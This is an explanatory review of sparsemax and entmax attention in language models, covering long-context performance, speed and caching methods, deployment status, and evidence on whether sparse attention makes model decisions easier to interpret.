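Language models now read very long texts, which makes the dilution of softmax attention worse. Suppose one relevant word scores 5 points above all the others, which tie. Softmax gives it a weight of about 0.13 among 1,000 words, but only about 0.0015 among 100,000. Sparsemax and 1.5-entmax give it a weight of 1 in both cases, because its lead exceeds the 1 and 2 points they respectively require to give one word all the weight.

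Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, prove a general version of this point. An extra word always takes some weight from the others under softmax, but under entmax it takes none if its score is low enough. They also point out that entmax with a fixed scale can discard too much in long texts, because the spread of scores tends to grow with length. Their remedy, ASEntmax, multiplies the scores by δ + β(log n)^γ before applying 1.5-entmax, where n is the length of the text and each head learns to compute β and γ from the input.

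They trained small transformers on sequences of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) to look up values by key, then tested them on much longer ones. They also trained language models with 420 million parameters on 2,048-token texts. The comparison included "scaled" softmax, which adjusts the scores for sequence length but never gives a weight of zero. In the table, perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

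| Test | Softmax | Scaled softmax | 1.5-entmax | ASEntmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup, 256 times training length (% correct) | 80.2 | 90.6 | 66.8 | 99.0 |
| Lookup, 1,024 times training length (% correct) | 3.0 | 26.7 | 9.3 | 95.3 |
| Finding a planted fact in 16,000 tokens (% correct) | 0.8 | 75.2 | 1.2 | 97.4 |
| Perplexity on 16,000 tokens of biomedical papers | 18.23 | 14.72 | 13.02 | 12.90 |

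Plain 1.5-entmax brought nearly all the improvement in text prediction. It helped retrieval little at these lengths, and was worse than softmax at 256 times the training length. The large retrieval gains required both zeros and learned scaling. All four methods performed about equally well on ordinary short benchmarks.

Sparsemax itself appears in that work only in a constructed test of whether a model's representations of a text and of a version one token longer stay distinct. With softmax, the difference between the two representations shrank towards zero as texts grew. Entmax preserved the difference up to 128,000 tokens, and larger values of α preserved it better.

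Santos and colleagues test sparsemax more fully in Memory Mosaics, a relative of the transformer that predicts by averaging past examples according to their similarity. They show that sparsemax attention is equivalent to regression with an Epanechnikov kernel, a classical statistical method. This kernel gives no weight to examples beyond a certain distance, and sparsemax sets that distance separately for each query. On simple stories, sparsemax and its entmax relatives predicted better than softmax in models with one or eight layers, but the difference almost disappeared at twelve layers. When learning artificial languages from context, sparsemax was 94.2% accurate and softmax 93.9% with 1,000 training examples, and both reached 95.4% with 40,000. On the lookup task at four times the training length, sparsemax averaged 100% over three runs, compared with 93% for softmax in the same architecture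 and 99% for an ordinary softmax transformer.

Results on medical records are less favourable. *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) compares softmax, 1.5-entmax and sparsemax in two-layer transformers on four prediction tasks. Both sparse versions sometimes did worse than softmax. Sparsemax, for example, did worse at predicting high blood potassium. The paper attributes this to the model attending to the wrong places in the record, which sharper weights can't correct.

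### Speed, and another meaning of "sparse attention"

GPUs compute softmax attention quickly because its normaliser is a sum that a program can update as it reads the scores. The entmax threshold isn't a simple sum, so earlier programs had to pass over the scores repeatedly. *AdaSplash-2* describes a faster method for training, following a first version from 2025. The method sorts the scores into a small histogram in the GPU's fastest memory, estimates the threshold from that, and usually needs only one or two more steps to correct the estimate. It then skips blocks of the attention matrix that contain only zeros.

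This method is at least as fast as FlashAttention-2, a standard fast program for softmax, when more than about 60% of the blocks are zero, and can be over twice as fast when nearly all are. With fewer zero blocks, the extra work of finding the threshold tends to outweigh the savings. The tests used an Nvidia A6000 and didn't include FlashAttention-3, which uses features of a later generation of GPUs.

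The same work trained language models with up to 1 billion parameters, all with α = 1.5. The result depended on how the models represented word order. RoPE, a common method, rotates the vectors according to position. NAPE gives half the heads no position information and makes the other half favour nearby words. At 32,000 tokens, the average scores on RULER, a set of long-text tests, and on a test of learning from examples in the prompt were:

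| Position method | RULER, softmax | RULER, 1.5-entmax | Prompt examples, softmax | Prompt examples, 1.5-entmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 27.3 | 23.4 | 38.2 | 39.3 |
| NAPE | 36.8 | 39.4 | 46.1 | 62.2 |

A developer who simply swapped softmax for entmax in a RoPE model would therefore have lost ground on RULER.

"Sparse attention" more often refers to a different technique, meant to save computation. *Stratified Sparse Attention* (2026) defines it as selecting a subset of tokens, for instance by the top-k method described earlier, and applying softmax-style weights to them. The result only approximates full softmax attention. Sparsemax and entmax instead change the function that computes the weights, and in their basic form they still examine every score.

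*EntmaxKV* (Duarte, Couceiro and Treviso, 2026) combines the two ideas. When generating text, a language model stores vectors for all earlier tokens and normally reads all of them for each new token. EntmaxKV divides the stored vectors into blocks, uses a brief summary of each block to estimate which ones contain tokens above the entmax threshold, and reads only those. If those blocks include every token with nonzero weight, the result is exactly that of full entmax attention. Softmax gives every token some weight, so leaving out any token loses some of the total.

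With 1 million stored tokens, an attention step took 3.6 milliseconds, 2.88 times faster than full softmax and 5.5 times faster than full entmax. To test accuracy, Duarte and colleagues used the 1-billion-parameter NAPE models from *AdaSplash-2*. At 32,000 tokens, reading only 1,024 of them cut the softmax model's RULER average from 34.7 to 8.8, but the entmax model's only from 38.5 to 36.2. A version that varies the number of tokens it reads scored 41.2, more than the full calculation. An approximation has no obvious reason to do better, so gaps of two or three points on this benchmark, including entmax's lead over softmax with NAPE, deserve caution.

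### Software and deployed models

These functions are easy to try because Peters and colleagues released an entmax package for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The clinical study used this package. The code for AdaSplash-2 and EntmaxKV is also public.

There is no good evidence that a widely deployed language model uses sparsemax or entmax. The entmax studies from 2025 and 2026 train their own research models, with at most about 1 billion parameters, and report no deployment. A deployed model could still use one of these methods, because developers of the leading closed models rarely publish such details. But entmax became competitive with fast softmax programs only recently, first for training and then for text generation. In April 2026, *AdaSplash-2* left an optimised program for generation to future work, and EntmaxKV followed in May. Much of the favourable evidence on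 long texts comes from one research community in Lisbon that includes Martins. Santos and colleagues, who belong to it, write that larger models need testing but that they lacked the computing resources to do it.

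## Does sparse attention make a model's decisions easier to explain?

Martins and Astudillo argued that zero attention weights narrow down which inputs could have mattered, but supported this with only four example sentences. Later tests support the weaker claim that people can often guess a model's output from the words that sparse attention selects, though they do about as well with the top words from softmax attention. There is less evidence that the selected words caused the output.

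### What a zero weight rules out

When sparsemax gives a word zero weight, that word's vector drops out of the attention average. Softmax includes every vector, so anyone who wants a short explanation has to pick a cut-off, such as the five words with the largest weights.

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, compare selecting words with softmax and sparsemax to older ways of choosing features for a linear model. Taking the top softmax words is like training a model and then discarding the features with small coefficients. Using sparsemax is more like training with a penalty that drives some coefficients to exactly zero, so the model itself works without those features. Treviso and Martins therefore consider sparsemax's selections more faithful, meaning that the selected words better reflect what caused the output.

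Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, object that attention usually weighs internal vectors, each of which already mixes information from many words. In a recurrent network, a word's vector also carries information about the words before it, and in a bidirectional one, about the words after it too. Earlier layers of a transformer mix information in a similar way. In "the film was not good", the vector for "good" may already contain the negation, so attention could give "not" a weight of zero even though that word decided the answer.

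Researchers had already argued in 2019 over whether softmax attention explains a model's decisions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace reported that attention weights correlated only weakly with measures of feature importance, which estimate how much each input word affects the output. They also found that very different attention weights could produce nearly the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a weak correlation doesn't disqualify attention as an explanation, because measures of feature importance are not the ground truth either.

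Meister and colleagues repeated a central experiment from this dispute, forcing a model's attention away from its original weights. Accuracy on IMDB film reviews fell from about 90% to 76% when they froze the rest of a recurrent network, but stayed at 90% when they trained a new network under the same pressure. They infer that the new network had moved information between its internal vectors, so information about a word need not stay at that word's position.

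### Guessing the output from the selected words

Treviso and Martins treat explanation as communication. A classifier labels a text, an explainer picks some of its words, and a "layperson" tries to guess the label from those words. The score is the share of guesses that match the classifier's output, whether or not that output is correct. The layperson was a simple model trained on such selections or a human. The classifiers were recurrent networks with softmax, sparsemax or 1.5-entmax attention.

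For the human test, two people judged 200 IMDB reviews and 200 sentence pairs from SNLI, the inference dataset that Martins and Astudillo had used. The judges saw the selected words as a shuffled word cloud. For SNLI, the words came from the premise, and they could also read the whole hypothesis.

| Explanation | Average words shown, IMDB / SNLI | Correct guesses, IMDB (%) | Correct guesses, SNLI (%) |
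|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, softmax model | 5 / 4 | 73.50 | 65.75 |
| Erasure, softmax model | 5 / 4 | 89.25 | 72.50 |
| Softmax, top words | 5 / 4 | 89.25 | 72.00 |
| 1.5-entmax, top words | 5 / 4 | 89.25 | 70.00 |
| Sparsemax, top words | 5 / 4 | 89.00 | 68.25 |
| 1.5-entmax, all non-zero words | 27.2 / 12.9 | 86.50 | 75.25 |
| Sparsemax, all non-zero words | 12.8 / 8.0 | 87.75 | 72.25 |

The first three rows are for explanations of the same classifier, so their scores are directly comparable. Attention beat gradients, which rank words by how strongly a small change in each would affect the output. With 200 reviews, the gap of almost 16 points on IMDB is too large to be chance, but the 6-point gap on SNLI is less certain. With machine laypeople, attention also beat gradients on all five datasets, by between 1 and 10 points.

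Attention's tie with erasure is less informative because attention chooses the words in both methods. This version of erasure repeatedly blanks out the word with the most attention and reruns the classifier.

The results for sparse and dense attention are mixed, and the comparison is less exact because each type of attention belongs to a separately trained classifier. When people saw the same number of words, softmax did as well as the sparse versions on IMDB and slightly better on SNLI. When people saw every word with a non-zero weight, the sparse versions did slightly better than softmax on SNLI, but they showed two to three times as many words. On IMDB, these longer selections did slightly worse than five softmax words. The practical advantage of sparse attention here is that nobody has to choose how many words to show.

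Machine laypeople can also be a poor guide to human ones. On the same 200 SNLI pairs, the machine predicted correctly 88% of the time from the top sparsemax words and 76.5% from the top softmax words, while people did slightly better with softmax. The machine learns from many such selections, so it can use patterns that mean nothing to a person. SNLI also made its task easier, because it could predict about 74% of the labels from the hypothesis alone.

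Treviso and Martins then trained an explainer and a machine layperson together, using sparsemax to select the words. On IMDB, people guessed the classifier's answer correctly 96.75% of the time from fewer than three words on average. On SNLI, the machine layperson reached 93.5% but people only 58%. The explainer was sometimes given the classifier's answer during training, so it could learn to pick words that signal the answer even if the classifier hadn't relied on them. Treviso and Martins tried to limit this by banning common function words, usually hiding the answer from the explainer, and rewarding it for predicting the classifier's internal state.

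### Whether attention follows the words that matter

Guessing tests measure whether an explanation is plausible, meaning that people can use it to predict the output. Suppose a classifier has learned to call a review negative because it names a certain actor. An explainer that shows the word "dreadful" would lead people to guess correctly, even though the classifier didn't base its decision on that word. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that current evaluation practices reward persuasive explanations over faithful ones.

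Meister and colleagues tested faithfulness instead. They trained bidirectional recurrent networks and two-layer transformers on IMDB, SST (sentences from film reviews) and 20News (newsgroup posts sorted by topic). For both the internal vectors and the input words, they measured the rank correlation between attention weights and gradient-based importance. A correlation of 1 means the two measures rank items in the same order, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

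| Model and dataset | Internal vectors, softmax | Internal vectors, sparsemax | Input words, softmax | Input words, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, IMDB | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Recurrent, 20News | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Recurrent, SST | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Transformer, IMDB | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Transformer, 20News | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

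Sparsemax increased the correlation between attention weights and the importance of the internal vectors in five of the six cases. This is partly a result of how sparsemax works, because a vector with zero weight adds nothing to the average and passes no gradient back through its score. For the input words, the correlation fell in four cases and rose in two. When importance was measured by deleting words instead, the correlation fell in three cases and rose in three.

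They also tested a variant of sparsemax with adjustable sparsity on IMDB and found that the correlation between attention and input importance fell as attention became sparser. They conclude that, without concrete evidence, nobody should assume sparse attention helps interpretability. The table supports that caution better than their further suggestion that sparsity makes attention less faithful, since the direction of the effect depends on the model, the dataset and the measure.

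They also tested whether sparser attention concentrates importance on fewer input words. They measured concentration by entropy, which is low when a few words have most of the importance. In the preprint, the correlations between the sparsity setting and this entropy are all negative, from −0.41 to −0.94. That would mean importance becomes more concentrated as attention becomes sparser, but the text states the opposite. Either the sign or the interpretation must be wrong, so the result is hard to use.

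Their evidence that internal vectors mix many words is stronger. On a scale where 0 means a single word influences a vector and 1 means all words influence it equally, the averages ranged from 0.46 to 0.93. Sparsemax gave slightly lower values than softmax in five of six comparisons, so these figures don't support their suggestion that sparse attention may encourage more mixing.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Meister and colleagues mainly used gradients as their standard of comparison, but gradients gave the least useful explanations in Treviso and Martins' human test. A gradient shows how the output would respond to a small change in a word, and the words to which the output is most sensitive are not always the ones that tell a reader most about the answer.

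### A test with a known answer

*On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2022) avoids the need for such a yardstick by using a task in which only one part of the input matters. Each example contains nine small photographs. One shows a car, a plane or a bird, and the other eight show things from other categories. One network scores each photograph separately, attention uses the scores to average the photographs, and a second network decides which of the three classes is present. No photograph influences another before the attention step, so the objection about mixed vectors doesn't apply.

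Pandey and colleagues counted how often the relevant photograph received the highest score. When attention averaged the photographs themselves, replacing softmax with sparsemax raised this share from 79.8% to 91.4%, while classification accuracy was about 95% with either. When attention averaged vectors from the sixth layer of the scoring network, the share was 86.2% with softmax and 85.5% with sparsemax. On a simpler artificial dataset, sparsemax produced no real gain in either setting.

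Exact zeros may not explain the improvement where it did occur. Spherical softmax, which squares each score and divides by the total, gives zero only to a score of exactly zero, yet it focused correctly on about 91% of the photograph examples in both settings.

An accurate model can also focus on the wrong item. In one artificial example, the scoring network learned to rank one of the three classes below the irrelevant items. The second network could still classify those examples correctly from the resulting average, so the model got every example right but focused on the right item in only about two thirds of the examples.

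### Attention heads in a summariser

Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization*, examined a transformer that summarizes news articles. With softmax, some attention heads seemed to have clear roles, such as focusing on place names. But removing any single head made no significant difference to the summaries, except for the "copy head", which copies words directly from the article. A second model, trained from a different random start, had no place-name head.

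In the encoder, which reads the article, sparsemax set 97% of the attention weights to zero with almost no loss of quality. Using it throughout the model roughly halved the quality score. Baan and colleagues traced the drop to the copy head in the top layer of the decoder, the part of the model that writes the summary. They kept softmax in that layer for their main sparse model.

The sparse heads looked easier to interpret. They focused more sharply on particular parts of speech and on names, and nine of them now made a significant difference when removed. But when Baan and colleagues let the model shut off heads during further training, it could lose 43 of 64 with little effect, compared with 34 under softmax. Given the earlier results, they had expected fewer heads to be dispensable. Most of the heads with a grammatical or semantic focus disappeared, and most of those that remained attended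 to nearby positions. One remaining head focused almost entirely on the word "the". So a head with a recognisable pattern may contribute little to the output.

### Circuits and proofs

Researchers have recently looked beyond individual weights to circuits, the sets of connected parts that produce a particular behaviour. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) checks claims about circuits with a solver, a program that either proves a mathematical statement or finds a counterexample. Sparsemax suits a solver because it is piecewise linear. For any fixed support, each probability is a linear function of the scores, so the solver can work through a set of linear cases instead of handling softmax's exponentials.

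This worked directly in a model with about 8,000 parameters, where the solver checked circuits for matching quotation marks and brackets on 128 inputs each. In a model the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, switching to sparsemax raised the prediction loss from 3.134 to 3.197. Sparsemax alone did not make a proof feasible at that scale, because computing the scores still requires multiplying query and key vectors. Somani therefore replaced two attention heads with short symbolic programs that select tokens by identity and position, then adjusted only those heads' remaining weights.

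The resulting circuit chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark, and has three connections. The solver proved four properties over 1,280 listed prompts:

- The circuit always makes the correct choice.
- Irrelevant changes to the text don't affect the choice.
- Each connection is necessary for some prompts.
- Small disturbances to the circuit's final internal vector don't change the choice.

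The proof covers only this modified model and these prompts, and Somani reports a counterexample outside them. The circuit is also not the model's only way to get the answer, since the full model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts with both replaced heads removed.

Sparsemax contributes little to this larger proof, since a program does the selecting in the verified circuit. Somani suggests that the method may also work on models trained with softmax. Sparse weights within each head also don't guarantee a small circuit. In the bracket task, every head in the model used sparsemax, but the only circuit that matched brackets without error on new prompts needed all 144 heads.

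Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, get smaller circuits without sparsemax. They start from a trained softmax model and add a gate to every connection between two tokens. Each gate is open or closed, with a probability that depends on the two tokens' vectors. Further training reduces the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss near its original level. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention connections, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

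Sparsemax could not remove this many connections. Its weights must sum to one, so every token has to attend to at least one position in every head, whereas gates let a token attend to nothing. On the 64-token texts used for GPT-2, sparsemax would keep at least 1.6% of the connections.

Draye and colleagues then searched for the smallest sets of parts that accounted for 90% of a model's preference for the right answer on several standard tasks. The sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. For example, to copy a letter from earlier in a sequence, GPT-2 needed 61 heads before the change and 9 after. These tests intervene on the model's parts and measure the effect, so they assess faithfulness more directly than guessing tests do. They also partly answer the objection about mixed vectors, because information moves between positions in a transformer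 only through attention, and closing most connections in every layer leaves far fewer paths to trace.

A smaller circuit still needs interpreting, and Draye and colleagues warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations. Barez and colleagues, including Draye, likewise say such methods make models easier to analyse but not completely understandable.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparsemax is also used in tools that examine a model from outside. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a large dictionary of "concepts", using only a few for each vector. Researchers then look at which inputs activate each concept. A common design keeps the K strongest concepts for each vector, where K is fixed.

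Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, used sparsemax to set the number of concepts for each input. Their autoencoder scores every concept, applies sparsemax and rebuilds the input vector from the concepts that remain. They tested it on GPT-2 Small and the image model CLIP. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it used an average of 24 concepts per image, compared with the usual setting of K = 32.

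To test the concepts, they rebuilt CLIP's image vectors from only the 50 concepts most often active for each class, then measured how well CLIP could still classify ImageNet photographs. Accuracy was 34.9% with a standard autoencoder and 60.0% with theirs. Adding only sparsemax to the standard design raised accuracy to 55.3%, so sparsemax accounted for most of the gain. On GPT-2 Small, their autoencoder also rebuilt the internal vectors more accurately than the five alternatives at every dictionary size. These scores show that the concepts preserve useful information, but the only evidence that people can understand them is example images.
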